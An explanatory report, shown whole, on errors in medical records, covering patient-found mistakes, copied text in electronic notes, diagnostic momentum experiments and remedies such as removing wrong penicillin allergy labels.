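For *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those considered it serious. The mistakes that patients called very serious most often concerned diagnoses (27.5%) and medical history (23.9%). In a smaller survey, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of respondents had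 noticed errors in their records.

One of these patients, a pianist, had gone to the doctor about hand pain and found a note recording no such pain. Another had a low blood pressure of 86/56, and her note added that "she denies any symptoms of lightheadedness or dizziness". She wrote that she had told the nurse she felt faint. If she was right, the note combined a correct measurement with the opposite of what she had said, and a later doctor might have worried less about the low reading.

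Several patients objected that their records contained answers to questions nobody had asked. One patient's cardiologist kept writing that the patient "denied" shortness of breath but had never asked about it. So a reader cannot always assume that "denies" means somebody asked.

Bell and colleagues did not check the patients' accounts, which are themselves reported claims. Only 21.7% of the people they invited responded, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. But Berdahl's audio recordings, which do not rely on patients' memories, support the complaint about unasked questions.

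Patients sometimes also catch mistakes about findings. One patient found that the summary of a pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes, while the full report listed three. The patient said that the physician had read only the summary and that the third node changed the treatment options.

### Recording what somebody checked

An entry therefore needs both a heading and a record of what check, if any, somebody did. For example, *Impact of a Novel Electronic Medical Record–Integrated Electronic Form*, a study of asthma care, classed asthma as confirmed if the chart contained a lung-function test that met the criteria or a specialist had made the diagnosis. It classed asthma as suspected if there was only a history that fitted it.

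Adding more detail about the original event is useful, but it doesn't do the same job. Obeidat, Ud Din and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan*, list five things that international guidelines require in an allergy entry: the drug, the reaction, its severity, its date and the treatment given. None of the nine patients with a recorded allergy in their audit had all five. Even a complete entry, though, could leave the reader unsure whether anyone had ever tested the patient. Two invented entries show what could be added:

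> **Penicillin:** rash as a small child, type unknown. Reported by the patient, who heard it from her mother. Never tested.
>
> **Asthma:** diagnosed in 2019 from symptoms. No lung-function test on file.

"Never tested" is worth writing down for the same reason as "denies chest pain": without it, the reader would have to guess.

Clinicians can also record checks they didn't do. "Lungs clear to auscultation" already means that somebody listened with a stethoscope, but Berdahl and colleagues found many examination entries that their observers could not confirm. A box marked "verified" could become equally unreliable if software ticked it by default. It is safer if the check itself produces the record, as when a laboratory machine sends a dated result straight to the chart. For an AI agent, that would mean saving the dated output of the directory lookup, not just the model's statement that it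 had looked.

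## How much of the record is copied, and how often does copying spread errors?

At some large American hospitals, clinicians copy about half of the text in their notes from earlier notes. When researchers checked the copied text from one intensive care unit, they found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Documented cases of harm are much rarer, though few studies have looked for them, and the main estimate, 2.6% of diagnostic errors, rests on five cases. These figures are shares of different things (words, notes and diagnostic errors), so it makes no sense to compare or multiply them.

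### How much text clinicians copy

Clinicians can paste a passage from elsewhere in the record into a new note. They can also start from the whole text of an earlier note and edit it, a practice called copy-forward.

The largest count comes from Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*. They analysed all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. Their program counted any ten consecutive words as duplicates if the same run appeared in the patient's earlier notes. By this measure, 50.1% of about 33 billion words were duplicates. Note writers had taken 54.1% of the duplicated text from their own writing and 45.9% from somebody else's.

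The duplicated share rose from 33.0% of the text written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but the true rise was probably smaller. The data begin in January 2015, so a passage that a doctor copied in early 2015 from a 2014 note would presumably have counted as new. The overall figure could be too low because the program missed paraphrases, or too high because it may have counted text from a shared template as copying from a colleague.

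*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) covers 60,127 notes that doctors wrote in one intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. The hospital's software logs the origin of every character, so the researchers didn't have to infer copying from matching words. In notes by residents, the copied share rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The rest came from templates. Senior doctors wrote much shorter notes and did not copy a larger share over time. An older study of 23,630 hospital notes, which ECRI (2017) summarises, found a similar mix, with 46% of the text copied and 18% entered by hand.

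Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they define copying differently. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) reviews 51 publications. One study in the review found copied material in only 10.8% of outpatient notes. Another found it in 372 of 1,891 inpatient notes, but only six of those 372 were unchanged copies of earlier notes. A note can therefore contain a lot of copied text even after its author has edited it.

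The trend may also be changing. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied-forward text in emergency notes that doctors wrote with AI assistance, but the researchers did not check whether those notes were accurate.

### Why they copy

Clinicians mostly say that they copy to save time. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students. One called the tools "a survival mechanism", and all 22 said that copying can put errors into notes. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) followed surgical teams who spent three to four hours of each 12-hour shift using the record. One surgeon said that anybody who edited every copied note properly would spend far more time at the computer than with patients. The researchers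 also watched a resident discover that a note copied from the day before still listed a feeding tube the patient no longer had.

US payment rules also encouraged copying by rewarding long reviews and examinations. Changes in 2021 and 2023 largely removed that incentive, according to PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a commentary published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Doctors now need to record only the history and examination relevant to the visit. Yet in one widely used record system, notes kept getting longer. The surgeons in the 2026 study still blamed billing for much of what they wrote, and one had built templates to include a required number of examined body systems. Doctors may still be relying on habits and templates that developed under the old rules.

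Clinicians also copy because record systems scatter information. Each visit needs a new document, and each author usually writes a separate one. At the University of Pennsylvania, the average note of a telephone call contained 42 new words, so a doctor would need to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. The reason somebody stopped a drug may be in one note among hundreds, and copying it into the latest note keeps it where the next doctor will look. Steinkamp and colleagues therefore consider copying a rational response to bad system design, and warn that a simple ban would make information harder to find.

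Copying also has advantages. The clinicians whom Corby and colleagues interviewed said it helps teams hand over patients and preserves the exact wording of reports from specialists such as radiologists. Tsou and colleagues note that retyping may cause more errors, and that 82% of physicians in one survey wanted copying to continue. A copied x-ray report that reads "faint shadow, possibly old" still contains the word "possibly", which a summary might leave out.

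### How often the copied text is wrong

Grattan and colleagues checked a random sample of their notes by hand. They drew 180 notes written by residents in 2022 and excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day. In the other 173, they highlighted the copied text and hid everything else. One reviewer compared the copied text with orders, test results, the log of medicines given and similar records from the 24 hours before the doctor finished the note.

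The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%). Most of the errors (320) were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient had been prescribed. Another 143 contradicted the other records, such as a note that listed a drug as withheld when the patient was still receiving it. The remaining 58 were outdated statements, such as a plan to stop a heart drug that the team had since restarted.

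The 86% figure does not mean that 86% of copied text is wrong. A typical note in the sample contained roughly a thousand words of copied text, which could include many correct statements alongside three errors. The researchers did not count the correct statements, so nobody can calculate an error rate per statement.

It is also unclear how many of the errors copying caused. The reviewer did not check typed text for comparison, and a busy doctor who writes a plan from scratch might forget the same antibiotic. Notes with a larger share of copied text did not have more errors overall. They did have more outdated statements, the least common type of error, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 would be perfect).

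The reviewer could not check what patients had said about their symptoms, because the record held nothing to compare it with. The count of 521 errors therefore leaves out mistakes in many of the reported claims.

Copying can propagate an existing error or create a new one. Grattan and colleagues name both possibilities but do not count them separately. Tsou and colleagues describe a case of propagation. The first note about a feverish infant wrongly recorded no exposure to tuberculosis, although the child had recently been in a country where the disease is common. Doctors copied the statement at later visits for two weeks, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis. The child survived with serious lasting damage.

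A correct statement becomes an error when somebody copies it to a place where it doesn't apply. PSNet describes a 56-year-old man whose record listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy. His wife often came to the clinic with him, and somebody had copied her history into his record. The outdated statements in the intensive care notes are the same kind of error, since they were true when first written.

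Comparing a copied entry with its original is not enough to correct a record, because the reader also has to check whether the statement applies to this patient today. Tracing the tuberculosis entry back to the first note may reveal that nobody asked about travel, while the hysterectomy traces back to an accurate entry about a different person.

### How often copying harms a patient

Tsou and colleagues found only two studies that linked copying to patient outcomes. One of them, *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013), is the source of the 2.6% figure. Software searched 212,165 primary care visits at two US health systems in 2006 and 2007 for patients who returned or went into hospital unexpectedly within two weeks. Physicians then reviewed nearly 2,000 records, including some from a comparison group, and confirmed 190 diagnostic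 errors. In 14 of these (7.4%), the clinician had pasted earlier notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to the error in five of those 14 cases, or 2.6% of the 190.

The figure is therefore a share of confirmed diagnostic errors. It can't be used to estimate how risky a copied note is, because the researchers did not count the visits where copying did no harm. With only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The visits took place almost 20 years ago, and clinicians probably copy more now.

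*EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* (Dean, 2018), a commentary on the dangers of copying, misreports this figure. Dean writes that reviewers attributed more than 35% of the 190 errors to copying mistakes, which would be about 68 errors instead of five. In the original study, the 35% applies only to the 14 errors in which a clinician had pasted earlier notes. Readers of Dean's article would have to check that study to notice the mistake.

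Legal claims also suggest that serious harm is uncommon but does occur. In CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk*, a claims manager at the insurer, which covers Harvard's hospitals against malpractice suits, calls copying a rare factor in such cases. When it is a factor, the insurer pays more often. In one case, a podiatrist gave an 85-year-old woman a special boot for a blister, relying on a line in his note that said she walked regularly. He had copied that line from a five-year-old note, and she had since become unsteady. She fell on the way to her car, broke bones in her back and died after developing pneumonia in hospital.

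PSNet describes a case in which it is harder to tell how much copying contributed. A 38-year-old man was in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes repeated an identical examination, including the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9, a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs. The team did not rescan his spine until day 13, when the scan showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord. Surgeons operated, but six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck.

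The copied examination would have misled anyone checking the surgeons' notes for a change in his condition. But the team had also failed to record a small amount of blood or fluid near the cord on an earlier scan, and the nurse had written that the team knew about his legs. The surgeons may have examined him without updating the text, or not examined him at all. The nurse's entry might have corrected the record if the right person had read it, but in one study that PSNet cites, doctors opened fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

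A copied plan can also look like a treatment that has already started. In another case from Tsou and colleagues, an admission note stated that a patient should receive heparin to prevent blood clots, but nobody ordered it. Doctors copied the statement for five days, presumably believing the patient was getting the drug. Shortly after going home, the patient developed a clot in the lung.

### When repetition looks like confirmation

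"Chart lore" is clinicians' term for wrong information that colleagues have repeated in a record for so long that everyone assumes it is true. The Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry *Chart lore* lists unnecessary treatment among the consequences of chart lore. In *Lore in the literature*, a physician gives the example of a patient with a five-year history of congestive heart failure whose original heart scan was normal when somebody finally found it.

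*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain and whose record listed a history of "PE". The doctor took this to mean pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and ordered a scan to look for another one. The patient said he had never had one. The doctor then searched back through nearly ten years of entries and found that "PE" had originally stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted it under past medical history by mistake, others had carried it forward, and it had reached the problem list.

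A reader who sees the same diagnosis in note after note may become surer of it than the evidence justifies. Suppose a doctor thinks, before opening a record, that there is a 1 in 10 chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the patient once had a particular illness. The record contains one report of the illness, with a likelihood ratio of 3, which is about the ratio for a history of penicillin allergy in the Baltimore skin-test data. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

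Now suppose four notes mention the illness. If four people had each found out about it independently, the doctor could multiply by 3 four times:

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

The odds would be 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But if three of the notes copy the first, they would contain the same words whether or not the patient had ever been ill. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 25%.

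| Notes that mention the illness | Probability if the reports are independent | Probability if the later notes are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% |

Each copy of an entry is some evidence that the entry is true, because the person who copied it had a chance to notice a mistake, but this evidence may be weak. If each of the three copiers had a 10% chance of catching and removing a false entry, and never removed a true one, the entry's survival would raise the probability that it is true from 25% to only about 31%.

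Tsou and colleagues cite a survey of 143 dermatology residents in which 83% said they had copied another author's account of a patient's history without confirming it. The second of the two outcome studies in their review suggests that copied statements can be very weak evidence. When doctors wrote new statements that they had advised diabetic patients on diet and exercise, those patients were more likely to bring their blood sugar under control. Patients with copied statements did no better than patients with no statement, perhaps because in many cases the doctor hadn't given the advice again.

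Notes with different signatures can also share a source. In 18 of the 173 notes that Grattan and colleagues checked, the entire physical examination was text from another author. A reader could easily have thought that two doctors had examined the patient and agreed.

A correction usually appears in fewer places than the error it corrects. A neurologist writing in The Hospitalist describes a patient whose record listed the wrong kind of brain disorder. The neurologist put the right one in a consultation report and in each day's progress note, but the discharge summary still listed the wrong one. In the "PE" case, the emergency doctor added a statement that the patient had never had a pulmonary embolism. Hirschtick wondered whether later doctors would notice it, since the diagnosis had been "confirmed" many times in the record and denied only once. All those confirmations came from the letters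 "PE" in one old note. Several entries in an AI agent's memory can likewise come from a single remark.

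## Does an earlier diagnosis mislead the next clinician?

An earlier diagnosis can badly mislead the next clinician, but it doesn't always. In a simulated heart attack, a wrong diagnosis from the patient's family doctor cut the share of correct answers from 92% to 27% among medical students and from 95% to 65% among physicians. When other researchers put wrong diagnoses into written referral letters, accuracy did not fall. Most of these studies cover a single handover, so they can't show whether a diagnosis seems more certain as it passes through several people.

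### What diagnostic momentum means

*Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002) lists 30 ways doctors' mental shortcuts can fail. One is diagnostic momentum, in which a diagnosis becomes established without adequate evidence as people pass it along. It typically starts with someone's opinion, which need not be medical.

Croskerry writes that diagnoses may "gather momentum without gathering verification". Suppose a man has chest pain, and his sister says it could be a clot in the lung like their father's. He tells the paramedic it might be a clot. The paramedic writes "possible PE" (pulmonary embolism), and the triage nurse types "PE". By the time a doctor reads the entry, the clot may look almost certain, though nobody has tested for one.

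A doctor acting alone can make two related errors, premature closure and anchoring, while diagnostic momentum may involve several people, including the patient. In premature closure, a doctor accepts a diagnosis without checking it adequately. In anchoring, a doctor fixes on a first impression and adjusts it too little when later information points elsewhere. These errors can occur together, since a doctor who reads "PE" (pulmonary embolism) may anchor on it and stop looking for other diagnoses.

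The same doctor may also look mainly for evidence that supports a clot, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that experiments with vignettes (short written cases) often can't separate this from anchoring. They discuss an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient swayed physicians. The experimenters hadn't first asked the physicians what they suspected, so the suggestion might have shifted their first impression or changed how they read the evidence afterwards. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, but an inherited diagnosis can mislead in either way.

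### A simulated heart attack

*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Basel that tested one handover. Working alone, 156 fourth-year medical students each played a doctor on call in an emergency department and saw the same simulated patient, a 49-year-old accountant having a heart attack. The patient was a mannequin with a pulse and a moving chest, and an experienced physician answered questions through its speaker from a script.

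The patient told every student that he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and that the doctor had sent him to hospital urgently. A third of the students heard only that the doctor thought it was an emergency. Another third heard that the doctor thought it was a heart attack, and the rest heard that the doctor thought it was a pulmonary embolism. The students therefore inherited a reported claim about an assessment that the doctor had apparently made by phone.

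A clinician had to ask the man for the details that suggested a heart attack rather than a clot. He had a pressing pain behind the breastbone that spread to his left elbow and neck, and he had smoked a pack a day for 30 years. He had no cough or swollen leg, and breathing didn't make the pain worse, all of which made a clot less likely.

After four minutes, a senior doctor came in and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Students who had heard the wrong diagnosis got a fifth minute to test it. Because of the students' results, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 physicians, most of them several years out of medical school.

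| | No diagnosis passed on | Correct diagnosis passed on | Wrong diagnosis passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who were correct | 48 of 52 (92%) | 49 of 52 (94%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Students who were correct or ordered a full heart tracing (ECG) | 51 of 52 (98%) | 50 of 52 (96%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |
| Physicians who were correct | 20 of 21 (95%) | Not tested | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Physicians who were correct or ordered a full ECG | 21 of 21 (100%) | Not tested | 21 of 23 (91%) |

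In the group that heard the wrong diagnosis, 31 of the 52 students (60%) and six of the 23 physicians (26%, misprinted as 19% in the paper's abstract) gave pulmonary embolism as their own answer. The other two physicians who were wrong gave a different diagnosis.

The physicians' ECG results are fairly reassuring, because an ECG would probably have revealed the heart attack before the mistake did much harm. The wrong diagnosis still affected what they did in the meantime. Only 21% of the physicians who heard it gave nitroglycerin, a drug for heart pain, compared with 76% of the others. Those who heard it were also more likely to examine the patient's legs and order a blood test for clots.

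The misled students knew as much about heart attacks as the students who got the answer right. But students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to reach the correct diagnosis. Few students tested the family doctor's idea that the patient had a clot, and the median student asked only one question about a clot's symptoms or risk factors.

The size of the effect on physicians is uncertain. Meyer and colleagues planned to recruit about 80 but stopped at 44 because the difference had already passed their threshold for stopping early. Trials that stop for this reason tend to overestimate effects. By a rough calculation, the true drop could be from about 10 to 50 percentage points.

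### Wrong diagnoses in writing

Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, found no such drop. They asked medical interns in Rotterdam (students on hospital placements) to diagnose six written cases that looked like referral letters from a family doctor. For each intern, two letters named only the main complaint, two also suggested the correct diagnosis, and two also suggested a plausible but wrong one.

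The researchers analysed the answers of 39 interns. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy averaged 0.46 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. With so few interns, the experiment could have missed a drop of about ten percentage points, but it would have detected one about as large as the drop among the Basel students.

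The suggestions did shorten the list of other diagnoses that interns considered. Interns named an average of 1.85 alternatives without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct suggestion and 1.42 with a wrong one. A shorter list could matter later, because a doctor whose patient gets worse can more easily switch to a diagnosis already on the list. Staal and colleagues counted the alternatives but did not judge their quality, so the shorter lists might also just have been more efficient.

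Part of the same team later got a more worrying result. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) gave 19 residents 12 written cases, with no time limit, and tracked their eye movements as they read. Each case came with a provisional diagnosis, which the researchers presented as a colleague's. Residents were correct in 57% of cases when that diagnosis was right and in only 20% when it was wrong.

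Residents who overturned a wrong suggestion had spent an average of 6.3 seconds looking at the facts that favoured the right diagnosis, compared with 3.9 seconds for those who accepted it. Those who accepted it were about as confident as the others (67% against 64%), so confidence was not a useful sign of the mistake.

However, every case in the eye-tracking experiment came with a suggestion, so the gap between 57% and 20% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Both experiments included a case of a twisted ovary that could pass for appendicitis. Among the interns, 2 of 12 diagnosed it without a suggestion, 2 of 15 with the wrong suggestion and 6 of 12 with the right one. If the residents' other cases were similar, the help from right suggestions may explain much of the gap. The researchers also asked residents whether they agreed with the colleague, which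 may have made agreement the easier answer.

### The effect of confidence

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with family doctors in England. The doctors read a short case, gave their own diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. Some then saw a list of at least 11 possible diagnoses from a decision aid, and all of them could learn more about the patient before giving a final answer. The researchers found no consistent effect from the lists, which they had expected to make doctors less certain and more willing to look further.

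This was not a test of inherited diagnoses, because the doctors had already made up their minds and a long list doesn't show which illness a colleague believes the patient has. The result about the doctors' own certainty is more useful. In the second experiment, 248 doctors could ask for up to seven further facts, which the researchers had chosen to be uninformative. For each extra point of certainty, doctors asked for about 8% fewer facts and had 32% lower odds of changing their diagnosis. More certain doctors also thought the uninformative facts supported their diagnosis more strongly.

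Kourtidis and colleagues measured certainty but did not alter it, so they can't show that it caused the other differences. A doctor who knows an illness well might reasonably be more certain and ask fewer questions. But if certainty itself makes doctors ask less, that would help explain how a wrong diagnosis could survive. The next doctor would receive a diagnosis that already looked certain and be less likely to ask the questions that might correct it.

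The third experiment suggests that doctors can treat very weak evidence as confirmation, such as seeing their own idea among a dozen possibilities. When the list included their own likely diagnosis, 9.4% of doctors changed their minds. When the researchers removed that diagnosis from the list, 18.9% did, about the same as among doctors who saw no list.

### When the earlier diagnosis is correct

Researchers can't ethically give real patients false diagnoses, but they can compare visits in which doctors received different information first. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) analysed 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and arrived short of breath, which can be caused by heart failure but also by a clot in the lung. In 4.1% of the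 visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure when recording the reason for the visit. In the rest, the nurse did not mention it and might write only "shortness of breath".

The figures below are adjusted for differences between the patients, such as age, earlier clots and recent admissions for heart failure.

| | Heart failure mentioned | Heart failure not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
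| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctors ordered a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Doctors found a clot during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Doctors found a clot within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

If the nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly for patients who were unlikely to have a clot, fewer of those patients should have turned out to have one. The last row shows no clear difference, so Ly and colleagues conclude that the mention probably delayed the diagnosis of some clots. The evidence for delayed diagnosis is weaker than the strong evidence for less testing, because the unadjusted rate of clots found during visits that mentioned heart failure, 0.05%, amounts to about two patients.

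The patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure had generally had it for longer and been in hospital for it more often. Some may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was getting worse again, so the doctor might have responded to the patient rather than the nurse's entry. The researchers compared visits to the same doctor, but they could not adjust for anything the record left out.

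All of these patients had heart failure, so the nurse's entry was accurate, and the diagnosis was already elsewhere in the record. The entry could mislead only because heart failure might not be the reason a patient was short of breath that day. Verifying entries more thoroughly would not prevent this kind of mistake.

A psychiatric diagnosis can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by McDonald and colleagues in which nurses read about a patient with a possible heart attack. On average, the nurses estimated the probability of a heart attack at 50.6% when the patient had no mental illness, 49.5% when the patient had anxiety, and 35% when the patient had psychosis.

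Clinicians can also rely too heavily on an earlier test. *Diagnostic momentum in physical therapy clinical reasoning* (2024) tested this with 75 physical therapists, who read about a patient with left shoulder pain and warning signs of a heart attack. Of those who read only this information, 31.4% would have referred the patient to another clinician, compared with 12.5% of those who also read that an exercise stress test had ruled out a heart attack. Most therapists in the second group who chose to treat the shoulder gave the test as their main reason.

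Giving a negative test some weight is reasonable because it is a finding and not just an opinion, but a heart attack can begin after the test. The percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 therapists and 5 of 40, so the gap would have been much smaller if a few therapists had answered differently. More than two thirds of the therapists who never saw the test result also chose to treat the shoulder, so the test accounts for only a small part of the missed warning signs.

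### Why the results differ

Staal and colleagues suggest that their interns resisted the wrong suggestions because they were inexperienced. Beginners can't yet rely on recognising patterns, so they may work through a case more deliberately and notice what doesn't fit. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Basel results, where a wrong diagnosis misled students much more often than physicians.

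A more likely explanation is that the interns had all the facts in front of them, while the Basel students had to ask for them. A wrong diagnosis can keep a doctor from asking a question, but a doctor who already has the facts in a letter doesn't need to ask. This fits Meyer and colleagues' finding that students who asked about the pain did better. It doesn't explain the residents' results in the eye-tracking experiment, where they also had all the facts on the page, unless most of the difference there came from correct suggestions helping them.

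Time pressure is another possibility, since the Basel participants had only four or five minutes and neither written-case experiment set a time limit. The direct evidence is mixed. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) gave 39 emergency physicians a written case of pulmonary embolism that didn't name the diagnosis. One version put the classic clues first, in familiar medical terms, and the other scattered the same facts through the text in plainer words. Some physicians had only 62 seconds to read the case.

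The wording affected whether physicians listed a pulmonary embolism among their top three diagnoses. The time limit had no statistically significant effect on whether they listed it, although physicians under time pressure who listed it were more likely to put it first. Monick and Zhang cite two earlier studies in which doctors who worked fast were as accurate as those who worked thoroughly, and other research in which time pressure did harm. In Basel, four minutes was enough for 95% of the physicians who heard no diagnosis, so any effect of the time limit must have also depended on the wrong diagnosis.

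The difficulty of the case probably matters too. The Basel students did so well on their own that a correct diagnosis from the family doctor raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 65. If *p* is the probability that the earlier diagnosis is right, passing it on improves accuracy on average only when

2*p* > 65(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.97

So the family doctor would have to be right at least 97% of the time. In the interns' case of the twisted ovary, the right suggestion raised accuracy by 33 percentage points and the wrong one lowered it by 3, so a suggestion would help on average if it were right more than about 9% of the time. Neither threshold applies outside its own experiment, and the second is based on very few people. In another case, the interns did worse with the right suggestion (11 of 16 correct) than with none (12 of 12). Still, the comparison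 shows how passing on a diagnosis could do harm in easy cases and help in hard ones.

It is unclear whether a spoken diagnosis misleads more than a written one, because none of these researchers gave the same wrong diagnosis in both forms. The apparent source also varied between a family doctor, a colleague and a decision aid, which clinicians may not trust equally.

### One handover or a chain

These experiments show that a clinician may accept a wrong diagnosis from somebody else. Diagnostic momentum is the stronger claim that people treat a diagnosis as more certain with each handover. Staal's team asked participants in its two experiments how confident they were, and their confidence did not depend on the suggestion. Interns averaged 6.23 out of 10 without a suggestion and 6.36 with a wrong one. But participants were rating their own final answers after a single handover.

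A longer chain could even help, since everyone who sees the patient has another chance to notice the mistake. Suppose that each physician in a chain keeps a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time, as in Basel, no matter how many colleagues have already accepted it. The probability that it survives three physicians in a row is

0.26 × 0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 0.02

If momentum is real, the second and third numbers should be higher than the first, because later physicians see a diagnosis that their colleagues seem to have accepted. With invented values of 0.6 and 0.9, the probability would be 0.26 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 14%. None of the studies above measured the second or third number, but both may well be high, because some clinicians copy an earlier diagnosis without reassessing the patient.

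So far, the evidence on diagnoses passed from one clinician to the next comes mostly from individual cases. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* describes a patient whose doctors gave high-dose steroids for an autoimmune disease of the nerves that they only suspected. The patient actually had a functional disorder, in which the nervous system works abnormally without the kind of damage the doctors suspected. The steroids caused no recorded side effects. The case shows that a tentative diagnosis can lead to serious treatment, but not how often this happens or whether the doctors became more certain over time.

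Monick and Zhang propose studying sign-out, when an emergency doctor going off shift hands patients over to the next doctor. Researchers could test for momentum directly by following the same wrong diagnosis through several sign-outs, adding no new evidence, and asking each doctor how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

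## What has reduced these errors in hospitals?

Randomised trials support two remedies. One is testing patients who have a penicillin allergy label and removing the label if it is wrong. The other is medication reconciliation, in which a clinician checks a patient's list of medicines against other sources. Allergy testing clearly corrects records and reconciliation probably does, but neither has clearly made patients healthier. Several other widely recommended remedies, such as marking copied text, are supported only by expert advice.

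| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on records or care | Effect on patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and removing penicillin allergy labels | Randomised trial | Far fewer wrong labels, more use of penicillin | No clear change |
| Medication reconciliation | Randomised trials, mostly of larger packages | Probably fewer errors in medicine lists | Mixed results |
| Taking the history afresh | Uncontrolled studies, for allergies only | Many labels removed | Unknown |
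| Diagnostic time-outs and checklists | A small experiment on related methods | No fewer errors | Unknown |
| Restricting copy and paste | Before-and-after study | Less copying at first | Uncertain |
| Letting patients read their notes | Surveys and a before-and-after study | Patients find mistakes | Unknown |
| Marking copied text; dated addenda | Expert advice | Unknown | Unknown |

### Removing penicillin allergy labels

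Most people with a penicillin allergy label can take the drug safely, so some hospitals now run programmes to find them. Staff ask what happened when the patient took penicillin and estimate the risk of an allergic reaction. If the risk is low, they give a supervised dose. Some patients have a skin test first.

*Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical care for primary care patients* (Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports ALABAMA, a trial of such a programme. The researchers randomly assigned 823 adults with a penicillin allergy label, from 51 English general practices, to an allergy assessment at a hospital clinic or to usual care. Family doctors had excluded anyone whose history suggested a dangerous reaction.

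Of the 365 people tested, 335 had a negative result. To get the result into the record, the researchers wrote to each patient's family doctor and sent a task through the record software, asking the doctor to mark the allergy entry as an error. Patients received a booklet about their result, and doctors who later prescribed an antibiotic saw a pop-up saying that the patient could have penicillin. A year after joining the trial, 321 of the 335 no longer had an active allergy label. Among the 446 people who received usual care, two had lost theirs.

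Over the same year, 18% of the assessment group received penicillin as the first-choice treatment for an infection, compared with 3% of the usual-care group. The groups did not differ significantly in treatment failures, hospital admissions or deaths. Sandoe and colleagues had planned to make treatment failure their main outcome, but the pandemic slowed recruitment and they switched to prescribing, which needed far fewer participants. The trial could therefore have missed a modest effect on health. It also tested the allergy test, booklets and pop-ups as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of the allergy test.

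Programmes in ordinary hospitals get similar results, though the evidence comes from weaker study designs. In *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling*, Nürnberg, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies and found that staff had removed the labels of 80% of 6,269 patients. Most of the studies were small and took place at a single hospital, and some included only low-risk patients.

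A removed allergy label can come back if the patient still believes they are allergic and says so at the next hospital. Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2024) phoned 351 people six months after a negative test for *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*. Of these, 23 (6.6%) still considered themselves allergic and 34 (9.7%) were avoiding penicillin. Most of the 23 had felt unwell after the test or a later course of antibiotics, so some had a reason for caution, but five reported no such problem. The researchers did not check whether any labels had reappeared in the records. At a US veterans' hospital described in *Rising to the Challenge*, staff wrongly restored one of 53 removed labels and later corrected the mistake.

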